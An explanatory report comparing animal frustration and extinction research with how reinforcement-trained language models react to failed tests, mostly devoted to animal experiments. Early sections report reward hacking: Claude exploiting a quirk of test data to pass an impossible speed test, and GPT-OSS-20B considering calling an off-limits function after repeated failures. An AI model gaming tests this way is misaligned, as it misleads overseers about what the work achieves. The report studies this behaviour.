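# Frustration effects in reinforcement-trained models when expected reward is withheld

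## What it means to withhold an expected reward

Frustrative nonreward is an animal's reaction to the omission, reduction or delay of a reward it had learned to expect. Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026), in *Frustrative nonreward*, trace its study to 1925 and the psychologist Edward Tolman, who argued that animals learn to expect rewards. An animal may press a lever harder, search elsewhere, attack a companion or, if it was rewarded only occasionally, keep responding long after the rewards stop. Developers now train large language models partly by reinforcement learning, which also rewards some behaviour and withholds reward from the rest. One can study whether these models react to missing reward as animals do without deciding whether the models feel anything, because the question is about behaviour.

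A rat in B. F. Skinner's laboratory had learned to press a lever for food pellets. When the pellet dispenser jammed while Skinner was out, the rat kept pressing without reward, and the recorder traced its presses in an orderly curve. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a comparable coding task. Anthropic asked its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly tight time limit. Claude's first solution was correct but too slow, so it failed the tests, and more failures followed.

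When an expected reward is withheld from a rat or a model, we can ask whether it tries harder, how long it keeps going, and whether it tries something else. For a model, trying something else can include cheating. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, failed a programming problem 23 times and then wrote "I might cheat", meaning that it might call an off-limits function that returned the expected solution.

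A fourth question is whether cheating is harder to train out of a model if it was previously rewarded only some of the time. Animals rewarded intermittently tend to persist longer, once reward stops, than animals rewarded every time. A grader that catches a model's cheating on some occasions and misses it on others also rewards the cheating intermittently.

### Reward, expectation and extinction

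A reward, in this literature, is something an animal will spend time or effort to get. Reinforcement means delivering it after a response so that the response becomes more frequent. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* describes pigeon experiments in which a single helping of grain straight after a peck raises the rate at which a hungry bird pecks. When the food tray is disconnected, the rate falls to its original level or lower. "Extinction" refers to both the ending of the reward and the decline in behaviour that follows. It differs from forgetting, in which a response weakens through disuse, because an animal in extinction performs the response and gets nothing for it.

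The reaction to a missing reward depends on how what the animal gets compares with what it expected. Monkeys in Tolman's laboratory would ordinarily accept lettuce but refused it when they had expected a banana. Green and colleagues therefore distinguish frustrative nonreward from plain nonreward, in which the animal neither expects nor receives a reward. A rat that has never had food from a lever experiences only plain nonreward when it presses the lever and gets nothing. The need for an expectation is easy to overlook with language models, and it takes some work to say what a model expected.

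Withholding an expected reward can produce two short-lived reactions. The frustration effect is faster or stronger responding just after an expected reward fails to arrive than just after it arrives. An extinction burst is a brief rise in a behaviour's rate or force when its reward stops. Bursts are less reliable than their reputation suggests. Alessandri and Lattal (2025), in *Response-force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, cite several studies that found them unsystematic or attributed them to how experimenters measured responding. The absence of a burst in a language model would therefore not, by itself, show that the model differs from a rat.

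A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which responses are rewarded. Skinner at first used only continuous reinforcement, in which every lever press earned a rat a pellet, and extinction, in which none did. Around 1930, when he was running short of the pellets he made by hand, he asked himself why every press had to earn one. He first tried a fixed-interval schedule, which rewarded the first press made at least a minute after the last pellet. According to Carl Cheney's foreword to Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Skinner was amazed that the rats pressed more under this schedule. He next devised the fixed-ratio schedule, which gives a reward after a set number of presses.

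Partial reinforcement means rewarding a behaviour some of the time, rather than always or never. In animals, behaviour rewarded only sometimes lasts longer after reward stops than behaviour rewarded every time, which is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect. This effect is the basis for the worry about graders that miss some cheating and so reward it some of the time.

### How reward reaches a language model

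A language model is a network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Anthropic points out that predicting this text takes some grasp of emotion, since an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. So a model's behaviour after a failure may partly reflect how people in that text behave after failing. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant with a particular character.

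Reinforcement learning is part of post-training. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, summarizes the method as a cycle: sample several answers to each of many questions, change the weights to make the correct answers more likely, and repeat, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same questions. For code, a scoring program usually runs unit tests, which compare the output of the model's program with known results. The reward is commonly 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit.

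A model's reward is a number that a program computes, unlike the food a hungry rat receives. This number affects the model through changes to its weights.

A scoring program can also reward the wrong behavior. Reward hacking means obtaining a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend, and Claude's speed test ended that way. The test lists all shared a mathematical property. Claude noticed this in its reasoning and used the property to make its next solution run fast enough. The solution passed the tests, but it was no longer a general way to add up a list of numbers.

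### Withholding in training and withholding in context

In standard training, the reward never appears in the model's input. The training program scores each answer and adjusts the weights slightly, so the next answer comes from a slightly different model with no record in its input that the last one failed. *Withholding in training* means removing the reward while these updates continue. An experimenter might reward a habit for a thousand updates, stop, and count how many more updates pass before the habit disappears. This procedure is very close to extinction, but nothing in the model's input shows that the reward has stopped, so the model has nothing to react to in the way the rat reacts to an empty tray.

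*Withholding in context* means that a model with fixed weights meets failure or rejection within one conversation or task. This happens in deployment, where failures appear in the model's input. For example, when a coding assistant runs tests and they fail, the error message enters its input as text, and its next attempt depends on that text. The next task starts from the same weights.

When a rat presses a lever and finds the food tray empty, it can respond within seconds, and the same event changes what it has learned about the lever. Experiments on animals rarely need to separate the immediate response from the learning. In models the two occur separately, so it matters which one an experiment has tested. The frustration effect in animals appears within seconds or minutes of an omission, so its nearest counterpart is a model's next attempt after a failed test, with the weights fixed. The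 partial reinforcement extinction effect depends on a long history of reward, so its nearest counterpart occurs in training.

The distinction between the feedback a model sees and the reward that trains it is somewhat less clear when developers train coding agents on long tasks. The model reads the output of failed tests during an attempt, and after the attempt ends, training updates its weights based on a reward for the whole attempt. The model still doesn't see the reward, but this training can shape how it responds to error messages, because attempts that fail at first and then recover also earn reward.

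### What a model could be said to expect

If frustration requires a disappointed expectation, a model needs something equivalent to the rat's expected pellet. The three candidates behave quite differently when reward stops.

One possible counterpart to an expected reward is the reference level in the training algorithm. Most current methods compare each answer's reward with some standard, and the difference, called the answer's *advantage*, sets the direction and size of the weight update. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the standard comes from other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model samples eight answers, and the two that pass earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so in the simplest version each passing answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.25. If the reward then stops for all eight answers,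 the average falls to zero in the same step, and so does every advantage. This is a poor match for the rat's expectation, which persists after the reward stops. Some other algorithms train a separate network to predict the reward, and its predictions can stay high for a while after the reward stops, which is a closer match. In both cases the expectation is part of the training algorithm and does not appear in the text that the model reads.

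The next candidate is a representation inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. A *probe* is a simple readout that estimates some property from them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the full paper behind Anthropic's summary, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built probes for emotion concepts by having Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave each word a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's reading is how far a new activation extends along that direction. *Steering* means adding such a direction to the activations, or subtracting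 it, to change the model's behaviour. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" direction while Claude read descriptions of activities, those activities rose by an average of 212 points on a chess-style rating of its preferences; adding the "hostile" direction lowered them by an average of 303. Steering is evidence that the information in a representation affects what the model does, whereas a probe alone shows only that the information is present.

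Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used a probe to look for something like expected reward. Their target was the value of a partly written answer, which they define as

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_T) \mid s_t\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far and $r(s_T)$ is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if not. The value is thus the probability that the model, carrying on from this point, will end up right. Fewer than 1% of the numbers in a layer were enough to estimate it, and Xu and colleagues call these "value neurons". Before the first word of the answer the estimate was only moderately good. By the end it mostly scored above 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A further small set of neurons tracked changes in value from one paragraph to the next, and in one example dipped just where a flaw entered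 the reasoning.

That dip looks more like a disappointed expectation than anything in the training algorithm does. The evidence that the model uses its value neurons is weaker. Setting the top 1% of them to zero in a single layer cut one model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37%, depending on the layer, but barely affected its recall of facts. Zeroing random neurons had little effect on accuracy. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with neurons that carry unusually large activations. Zeroing those could badly damage a model's reasoning regardless of what they encode. A reading taken at the prompt may also be little more than an estimate of how hard the question looks.

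The remaining candidate is an expectation of success drawn from the text so far. A model trained to predict text will treat another pass as likely in a transcript where every earlier fix has passed, and another failure as likely after nine failures in a row. Value neurons may be part of how a model represents this expectation, but an experimenter can manipulate it by changing the transcript, without locating any neurons. A rat needs sessions of training to learn to expect food, while a model may form a similar expectation from one page of text and lose it after another.

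Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave three models a message reporting that a fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. They took a reading along a direction they call "task badness", built from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. The reading rose with the number of failures and levelled off at around ten, while larger numbers of seconds produced no comparable rise. If the transcript leads a model to expect failure, a reaction that depends on surprise should fade as failures mount. The reading therefore looks more like a measure of how much has gone wrong than a response to a broken expectation.

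The situation of a model facing tests that no honest program can pass may still deserve comparison with frustration. Green and colleagues include blocked goals among the situations that frustrate people, and they note that unsolvable tasks reliably do so. The model has more in common with a person given an unsolvable number puzzle than with Skinner's rat, which had already received a long run of pellets.

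In this report, a *frustration-like state* is a measurable internal state that grows stronger as a model's attempts fail. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. Such a state may build up after failure and drive the model to try harder, keep going or cheat. Alternatively, reward training may have made these responses to failure more likely because they tended to earn reward, in which case they could occur without a frustration-like state.

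## What animals do when a reward fails to come

Psychologists have argued over much the same two explanations in animals since the 1950s. They first had to establish that an animal expects a particular reward. Two experiments from Tolman's laboratory, both published in 1928, did this by switching the food. In one, Otto Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him hide a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. The monkeys refused the lettuce and, according to Green and colleagues, even became aggressive towards him. In the other, M. H. Elliott trained rats in a maze with wet cereal, then replaced it with sunflower seeds. The rats rejected the seeds, which rats usually accept.

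### When the reward shrinks

In 1942 Leo Crespi measured how cutting a food reward affects rats' running speed. Some of his rats had been getting 256 small pellets for each run along an alley, and others 16. When Crespi cut the larger reward to 16 pellets, the rats that had been getting 256 slowed to below the speed of those that had earned 16 all along.

If the rats had only learned that the reward was now smaller, they would have slowed to the speed of the second group, which had received the smaller reward all along. Instead they ran even more slowly, an extra drop that psychologists call *successive negative contrast*. Without the comparison group, researchers could not distinguish a reaction to disappointment from an ordinary adjustment to a smaller reward.

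Current experiments often use sugar water. Researchers typically give a rat a 32% sucrose solution for ten five-minute sessions, then switch it to a 2% solution. The rat drinks much less and shows signs of stress, then recovers over the next few sessions. Infusing the anti-anxiety drug diazepam into the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, eliminates the drop in drinking. Partly because of findings like this, Green and colleagues treat frustrative nonreward as an emotional state and a form of stress, not only as a learning effect.

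In all these cases, the animals refused food, ran more slowly or drank less after a disappointment. The idea that frustration makes an animal try harder comes from a different experiment.

### The double runway

In 1952 Amsel and Roussel joined two runways end to end. A rat ran down the first to a goal box, ate the food there, and then ran down the second to another goal box that also held food. Once the rats had learned the routine, Amsel and Roussel left the first box empty on half the trials. The rats ran the second runway faster after an empty first box than after a full one, which is the original form of the frustration effect.

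Amsel's theory distinguishes two kinds of frustration. Primary frustration is an unlearned, unpleasant reaction to the missing reward. It briefly adds to the animal's motivation and invigorates whatever the animal does next, so in the double runway the animal runs faster towards more food. Anticipatory frustration is learned. After enough disappointments, the sights and smells that come before the goal box start to evoke frustration while the animal is still on its way.

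Anticipatory frustration can push in either direction. It may energise the approach, or it may set up a conflict in which the animal hesitates because it expects both food and disappointment. Some rats that receive food on only some trials leave the start box faster than rats that always receive it, which fits the energising version. Green and colleagues point out that researchers know much less about this effect, and that some of them attribute it to uncertainty making the reward more attractive, with no frustration involved. (Amsel also used anticipatory frustration to explain why partial reinforcement produces persistence.)

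A theory in which frustration can either speed an animal up or slow it down is hard to test unless it specifies when each will happen. Skinner also believed that a pigeon becomes frustrated when its pecks are no longer rewarded, but he used this to explain why pecking declines. The frustrated bird coos, hurries about the cage and flaps its wings, so it has less time to peck. Amsel's theory does at least predict that frustration will speed the animal up in the double runway, where the next response is already well learned and leads to food.

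### Does missing food speed a rat up, or does eating slow it down?

The double runway result is a difference between two speeds:

$$\text{frustration effect} = \text{speed after omission} - \text{speed after reward}.$$

A positive difference could mean that the empty box made the rat run faster. It could equally mean that the full box made it run slower, because a rat that has just eaten is briefly less eager for more food. Green and colleagues consider this the most plausible alternative to Amsel's reading. If it fully explained the difference, frustration would play no part in the effect.

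To separate the effect of expecting food from the effect of eating it, some experimenters compared omissions that followed a signal for food with omissions that did not. The animals responded more vigorously when the signal had led them to expect food. Eating could not account for this difference, because no food arrived in either case.

In 2003, Stout and colleagues tested rats in a Skinner box instead of a runway. Each trial had two parts. In the first, the rat's response sometimes earned food and sometimes did not, with no signal to show which would happen. In the second, it always earned food. The experimenters varied the gap between the two parts from 2 seconds to 20. With the short gap, rats responded faster after an omission than after food, as in the double runway. With the long gap, the difference disappeared because rats responded more slowly after an omission, and faster after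 food, than they had with the short gap. An energising reaction to the omission may have worn off during the longer wait, along with the effect of eating.

So both explanations were right about this experiment. Omission energised the rats, but the effect was smaller than the raw difference. Both effects faded within seconds, so it is easy to miss a frustration effect by measuring too late.

Vigour can be measured by duration as well as speed. Mármol Contreras, Vasquez and colleagues (2023), in *Bar press durations as a reliable and robust measure*, recorded how long rats held a bar down at each press. They trained 16 rats to press for sugar pellets. Half earned four pellets each time they completed the required number of presses, and half earned one. When all the rats then got one pellet, those used to four held the bar down for longer than before, even though the number of presses required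 hadn't changed. In a related test, rats went through a period without reward, and their presses became shorter once they began to earn it again.

Mármol Contreras and colleagues take the longer presses as a direct measure of frustration, and they rule out extra effort as the cause. But the rats also had less to eat after each round than before, and the comparison with rats that had always earned one pellet does not fully separate the effect of eating less from the effect of disappointment.

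People react similarly. Green and colleagues describe experiments in which participants pressed harder after the experimenters blocked a reward. Frustration and brain activity in areas including the amygdala were greater when people had been close to the reward or had already put in a lot of effort.

### The extinction burst is less common than its reputation

Amsel and Roussel withheld food on only some trials. If primary frustration energises behaviour, stopping the food altogether should produce an extinction burst, but it often does not.

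The best-known figures on extinction bursts come from clinics, where therapists use extinction to treat problem behaviour. Lerman and Iwata's *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995) covered 113 data sets and found a burst in 24% of them. The figure was 36% when extinction was the only treatment and 12% when therapists combined it with other procedures, such as rewarding an alternative behaviour.

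In *An Analysis of the Extinction-Induced Response Burst*, Katz (2018) repeatedly alternated pigeons between several sessions with reward and several sessions of extinction, when the reward was withheld. Pecking rates measured over whole sessions never showed a burst. Some birds did peck faster in the first minute of a session, most often in the first session of each extinction phase, but the same bird might burst on one occasion and not on the next.

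It is also unclear when to expect a burst. Anselme and Güntürkün write in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (2026) that bursts mostly follow continuous and generous reward, and animals rewarded only some of the time do not show them. That would make sense if a burst depends on a confident expectation of reward. But Alessandri and Lattal cite an experiment in which bursts were no more likely after every response had earned food than after an average of one in five had.

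Frustration might show more clearly in the force of responses than in their rate, since frustrated people are often said to push harder. Two early studies, one of children and one of rats, found stronger responses at the start of extinction, but the apparent increase may have come from the equipment. Alessandri and Lattal noticed that in both studies, while responses were still earning rewards, the equipment did not record force above the level needed for a reward, whereas in extinction it recorded the full force.

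Alessandri and Lattal avoided this in their own experiment. Fifteen students pressed a sensor with the left thumb to earn points worth one cent each, and after 12 to 20 minutes the points stopped for a five-minute extinction period. Whether a burst followed depends on the comparison. Five of the 15 pressed harder at some point during extinction than they ever had in training, excluding the first two minutes of training. Nearly all of them reached a higher peak force in the first minute of extinction than in the last minute of reward. This second result is hard to interpret because extinction began after a two-minute break, and some students had pressed hard at the start of every session, including the rewarded ones. Alessandri and Lattal concluded that force had become more variable and that there was no systematic burst.

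One group of five students in that experiment behaved differently. During training, they had to press more and more gently to keep earning points. Each time the required force dropped, they earned nothing until they eased off. When the points stopped for good, they made more weak presses than the other students did, because training had taught them to respond to a missing point by pressing more gently.

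*Shaping the extinction burst* (2026) tested this idea directly by putting 20 rats through extinction several times. The rats kept bursting in later rounds when a burst of pressing brought the food back, but bursts became rarer when it did not. After bursts had failed, the rats did not burst even when a newly learned response also stopped producing food. An animal can therefore learn to burst because bursting worked before. This doesn't explain the first burst, which comes before any burst has been rewarded, but it does mean that responding vigorously when a reward fails to come is poor evidence of frustration unless one knows the animal's history.

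### A burst without frustration

The psychologist Timothy Shahan has also proposed an explanation for the first burst. While a rat is earning food, it spends some of its time eating, and it can't press the lever while it eats. When the food stops, the rat spends some of that time pressing instead, so it presses more per minute without being any more motivated.

Shahan bases the account on the matching law, the finding that animals divide their behaviour among activities in proportion to what each is worth to them. In simplified form,

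$$\text{share of behaviour given to the response} = \frac{V}{V + V_r + V_o},$$

where $V$ is the value of the response, $V_r$ is the value of activities connected with the reward, mainly eating it, and $V_o$ is the value of everything else the animal could be doing. Suppose that pressing and eating are each worth 1 and everything else is worth 0.1. The numbers are only for illustration, though Shahan too sets the first two values equal.

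| Situation | $V$ | $V_r$ | $V_o$ | Share given to pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing earns food | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Food has just stopped | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Pressing has lost most of its value | 0.09 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Pressing has lost nearly all its value | 0.02 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

When the food stops, $V_r$ drops to zero at once. The value of pressing falls more slowly because it depends on the animal's past experience with the lever, and during this lag the rat presses more than before. In this example, the burst lasts until pressing has lost about 91% of its original value.

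The same formula shows why bursts are often missing. If the reward takes little time to eat, $V_r$ is small and stopping the reward frees little time. With $V_r$ at 0.1 instead of 1, the share given to pressing starts at 0.83 and can rise only to 0.91. If a therapist introduces another reward worth 1 when the old one stops, the new activity replaces the time spent eating and the share stays at 0.48. That fits Lerman and Iwata's finding that bursts were rarer when clinicians combined extinction with other procedures.

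Whether an extinction burst appears may depend on how the experimenter calculates the response rate. Leaving eating time out of the calculation gives a higher rate before extinction and so a smaller increase afterwards. Researchers have had no standard practice for this in rat studies, and many do not report whether they left eating time out.

Toler (2025), in *Extinction Bursts Reexamined*, tested the idea. Rats and pigeons earned food for every response until the food stopped partway through a session. Every animal showed a burst when all responses were counted, but none did when Toler left out responses made during time the animal would have spent eating if food had come. In a second experiment, bursts were most common in pigeons when food suddenly stopped altogether. Bursts were weaker if food kept arriving regardless of what the birds did, or if they could earn it by doing something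 else.

These results explain much of what people have called extinction bursts, but they concern how *often* an animal responds. Free time cannot make a single press longer, so it doesn't account for the rats that held the bar down after their reward shrank. It also doesn't obviously account for a result that Green and colleagues report. In their experiments, a lever signals food, and rats press it although they don't need to. The rats respond more vigorously in their first session of extinction, and removing their adrenal glands, which greatly reduces stress hormones in the blood, eliminates the increase. If free time alone caused the increase, stress hormones should make little difference.

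Shahan's mechanism depends on time freed from eating, which a language model does not have. It therefore gives no reason to expect a burst when a model's reward stops, and it could not explain one if it appeared. A model might still show a learned burst because, like the rats that got their food back, it may have been rewarded in the past for trying harder after failure.

### Doing something else

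Animals also become less predictable when a reward stops. A rat may press with a different paw or at a different angle, and the students in Alessandri and Lattal's experiment pressed with more varied force. This variability appears to occur more reliably than a burst, and it can be useful. According to Anselme and Güntürkün, when hitting no longer earned young boys a reward, some began to do other things, such as play with toys, which adults could then reward.

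They add that most laboratory experiments leave little room for such behaviour, because a box with one lever offers few alternatives. When rats have a choice, they may abandon the option that has disappointed them. Green and colleagues describe rats that learned to associate one lever with 12 pellets and another with two. The rats preferred the first lever until its reward fell to two pellets, then switched to the other, although both levers now gave the same reward.

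*Resurgence* is a more specific change in which an old behaviour returns when its replacement is no longer rewarded. For example, an experimenter first gives a pigeon food for pecking a left-hand key. When the food stops, the pigeon eventually stops pecking. It then learns to peck a right-hand key for food. When the right-hand key stops producing food too, the pigeon goes back to the left one, even though pecking it still brings no food.

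Clinicians see resurgence when they teach someone to ask for things instead of behaving destructively, then gradually reward the requests less often. In *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, destructive behaviour rose to clinically unacceptable levels on many occasions. Resurgence appears much more common than the extinction burst, partly because the two are defined differently. In Lerman and Iwata's review, a behaviour counted as a burst only if it exceeded its highest level from when it was still earning rewards, whereas resurgence only required an increase over the previous stage of treatment, when the behaviour was already low.

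Of the animal patterns, resurgence most resembles a coding model returning to a forbidden shortcut after its honest fixes fail, but only if training once rewarded that shortcut. Cheating in a way the model has never tried before is closer to ordinary variability.

### What these reactions might be for

When a lever stops delivering food, an animal may press it harder or return to it days later. Anselme and Güntürkün argue that this behaviour wastes energy only because the experimenter has made sure that no reward is left to find. Outside the laboratory, food that has run out in one place may be a little deeper, somewhere else, or back next week, so an animal that has lost a reward does well to try harder, try differently or try again later. They attribute the extinction burst to trying harder, variability and resurgence to trying differently, and some forms of relapse after extinction to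 trying again later.

The examples come from animals looking for food. A European badger that doesn't find food quickly switches from digging slowly with one foreleg to digging faster with both. Australian foxes dig harder and harder for lizards in burrows, then eventually give up. Honey badgers soon turn to other prey when they find nothing.

The parallels are suggestive, but a badger digging faster isn't necessarily frustrated, and nobody has taken away a reward it was receiving. It may have learned that deeper digging finds food. We can know what a behaviour is good for without knowing what produces it, and natural selection could have favoured an emotion, a habit of learning, or both.

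Green and colleagues propose that the unpleasantness of frustration helps an animal break its attachment to a place that no longer provides the reward and look elsewhere, whereas Anselme and Güntürkün emphasise persistence and return. The two accounts can fit together as a sequence, and Green and colleagues cite an older theory in which an animal first puts in more effort, then searches for alternatives, and finally either gives up or changes its goal. But almost any reaction to failure fits some stage of this sequence, so testing it requires specifying in advance how long each stage should last or what should end it.

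### Species that learn from reward without these effects

Extinction is very widespread. Anselme and Güntürkün list it in mammals, birds, fish, amphibians, insects and molluscs. Frustration effects are less widespread, which suggests that they don't follow automatically from learning by reward. Mauricio Papini, one of Green's co-authors, has spent much of his career comparing how different species react to a disappointing reward. Rats and several other mammals show Crespi's extra drop after a reward shrinks. Goldfish, toads and turtles have generally adjusted to the smaller reward without the extra drop, and results from birds are mixed.

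Papini and his colleagues suspect that mammals needed a quick way to abandon a failing source of food because their large brains and active lives require constant feeding. This evolutionary explanation is speculative, and toads could also fail to show the effect because the task suits them badly. Comparisons between species are more convincing when each species has clearly learned the task and responds to the size of the reward.

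*Surprising nonreward and response effort* compares rats and pigeons that had to make more and more responses for each reward. Both species worked harder for five pellets than for one. After the food stopped, rats trained with five pellets gave up sooner than rats trained with one, as expected if losing a larger reward is more frustrating. Pigeons trained with the larger reward tended to keep going for longer, which would fit a bigger reward simply building a stronger habit. Even in rats the effect depended on the training, and it disappeared when each rat had worked for both sizes of reward.

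## Why behaviour rewarded only sometimes can last longer

Psychologists have known about the partial reinforcement extinction effect since 1939. In the standard experiment, one group of animals earns a reward for every response during acquisition, while another earns the same reward on only some trials, such as a random half. During extinction neither group earns anything, and the experimenter records how long each keeps responding. Anselme and Güntürkün point out that the partially rewarded group lasts longer even when both groups were responding at the same rate before the rewards stopped, so its persistence isn't just due to a higher starting rate.

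In some experiments, the less often a behaviour was rewarded, the proportionally longer it lasts once rewards stop. Gallistel (2012), in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective*, presents data from pigeons that learned to peck at a signal for food. Some got food on every trial and others on as few as one trial in ten. Once the food stopped, the birds fed on one trial in ten kept pecking for roughly ten times as many trials as those fed on every trial. Both groups therefore missed about the same number of expected rewards before they stopped pecking.

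### A simple learning rule predicts the opposite

Many theories of learning hold that an animal attaches a value to each response, which rises when the response earns a reward and falls when it doesn't. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known rule of this kind in 1972. In simplified form it is

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V),$$

where $V$ is the value, $r$ is 1 on a rewarded trial and 0 on an unrewarded one, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the animal learns. If every trial earns a reward, $V$ climbs to 1. If half of them do, it settles around 0.5.

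Now suppose that the rewards stop and $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each unrewarded trial removes 10% of the remaining value. After $n$ trials the value is $V_0 \times 0.9^n$, where $V_0$ is the value at the end of training. If the animal gives up when the value falls to 0.1, an animal starting from 1 gives up after 22 trials and one starting from 0.5 after 16. A different learning rate would change both numbers but not their order. By this calculation, the animal that was always rewarded should last longer, but in the standard experiment it usually gives up first.

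Gallistel also points out that if each unrewarded response reduced the value of responding by 10%, that value would halve in about seven responses. For a pigeon that earned food for an average of one peck in a hundred, the value of pecking would fall almost to zero long before the next reward. But animals on schedules like this respond steadily between rewards.

The same difficulty affects some standard reinforcement-learning programs. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, simulated an actor–critic model, in which a critic predicts reward and its prediction errors train an actor to choose responses. Responses that always earned a reward became about twice as strong as those that earned it half the time, so they took longer to fade. A learner that works only in this way should show the reverse of the effect usually seen in animals. To reproduce that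 effect, it would need an additional mechanism, which could be frustration but could also be a memory of recent outcomes or an estimate of how often rewards come.

### Noticing that the rewards have stopped

One explanation, which goes back to the psychologists Mowrer and Jones in 1945, is that an animal used to missing rewards takes longer to notice that anything has changed. If each trial brings a reward with probability $p$, the probability of $n$ unrewarded trials in a row is

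$$(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose that an animal concludes that the rewards have stopped once this probability falls below 1%.

| Chance of reward per trial | Unrewarded trials needed | Rewards normally expected in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 4.4 |

An animal that has always found food needs only one unrewarded trial to detect that the food has stopped, while an animal that found it on one trial in ten needs 44. As the chance of reward falls further, the number of expected rewards missed before detection levels off at about 4.6. So when rewards are rare, this calculation comes close to the pattern in Gallistel's pigeons, where the number of missed rewards stayed roughly the same even though trials to extinction varied greatly.

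The calculation assumes that the animal knows the exact chance of reward and uses a fixed cut-off. Gallistel's own version drops both assumptions. His ideal learner compares two descriptions of its history, one where the chance of reward stayed the same and one where it changed at some point. A description that allows for a change can always be made to fit at least as well, so the learner penalises it for its extra flexibility. Gallistel calculated how many trials such a learner would need to decide that a change was more likely than not. That number again grew roughly in proportion to the average number of trials per reward before the change.

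This explains why animals on thin schedules keep responding longer than others, but not why they keep responding as long as they do. In an experiment Gallistel describes, mice learned that a lever slid into the box ten seconds before a food pellet arrived. They pressed the lever and poked their noses into the food hopper. When the pellets stopped, the mice soon stopped checking the hopper, which suggests they had noticed the change, but they went on pressing the lever for much longer. Gallistel suggests that they checked the hopper to collect food and pressed the lever to find out whether food had come back. That is plausible, but it means that noticing a change and giving up are separate events, so a theory of how animals notice the change does not fully explain when they give up.

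A computer program can detect a change without having emotions. Redish and colleagues built a reinforcement-learning program that used the time since the last reward to work out which situation it was in. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013) notes that this program showed the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

### Learning to carry on after a disappointment

Amsel explained persistence as a learned response to anticipated frustration. A rat that finds food on only some trials may hesitate at first, but if it carries on, it sometimes finds food. In time, the anticipated frustration becomes a signal to keep going. When the food stops for good, this rat is frustrated on every trial, but it has learned to respond by continuing. A rat that always found food has not learned this, so frustration disrupts its behaviour.

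According to Amsel's theory, intermittent reward should produce persistence only in animals or people that learn to tolerate frustration. *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD* reports that he predicted children with ADHD would not become persistent because they do not learn this tolerance.

E. J. Capaldi's rival theory also holds that animals persist after failure because doing so has been rewarded before, but it replaces frustration with memory. If an animal gets nothing on one trial and food on the next, it learns that food can follow a failure. During extinction every trial follows a failure, so the memory of the last trial keeps prompting the response. The order of trials matters in this theory, because an unrewarded trial should build persistence only if a rewarded one comes after it.

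A 1999 experiment by Rescorla raised a problem for both the frustration and memory explanations. Pigeons saw two kinds of cue in the same session, one that always led to food and one that only sometimes did. Once the food stopped, they persisted longer with the cue that had only sometimes led to food, and later experiments with rats gave the same result. If frustration or the memory of a failure carried over from one trial to the next regardless of the cue, the birds should have persisted equally with both. The result therefore counts against a general carry-over between trials, but less clearly against frustration or memory that an animal has learned to connect with one particular cue.

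Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024) offer a different explanation in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*. They suggest that rewarded responses build up a tendency to respond, and unrewarded responses a separate tendency to hold back. Each grows quickly at first and then levels off. An animal that has always earned food begins extinction with no tendency to hold back, so the first few failures have a large effect, whereas more failures change little for an animal that is used to them and has already built up much of this tendency.

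To test this, Seitz and colleagues trained four pigeons to peck a key when coloured rectangles appeared on a screen. With two of the colours, pecking earned food on only a quarter of trials. For one of these two, the key was missing whenever no food was available, so the birds could not peck without being rewarded. The birds later persisted with the colour whose key had always been present, but not with the other. Amsel's and Capaldi's theories predict persistence with both, because the birds went without food equally often. However, four pigeons is a very small sample, and the researchers measured persistence against the number of pecks on the first day of extinction. Pecking seemed to decline quickly for the colours that had produced a burst of pecking on that day, and they acknowledge that the burst accounts for much of the difference.

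### Is it the failures or the lower rate of reward?

An animal fed on half its trials has experienced failures, but it has also had half as much food as one fed on every trial. Theories based on the rate of reward attribute its persistence to the lower rate, because a drop from a low rate to zero is harder to detect. Amsel, Capaldi and Seitz all attribute it mainly to the failures.

Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019) separated the two possibilities in rats in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*. They first compared a signal that always brought one pellet with a signal that always brought two. The second signal had twice the rate of reward, but the rats showed no reliable difference in how quickly they stopped responding to each. When one signal brought food on every trial and another on only half of them, the rats kept responding longer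 to the signal that brought food half the time.

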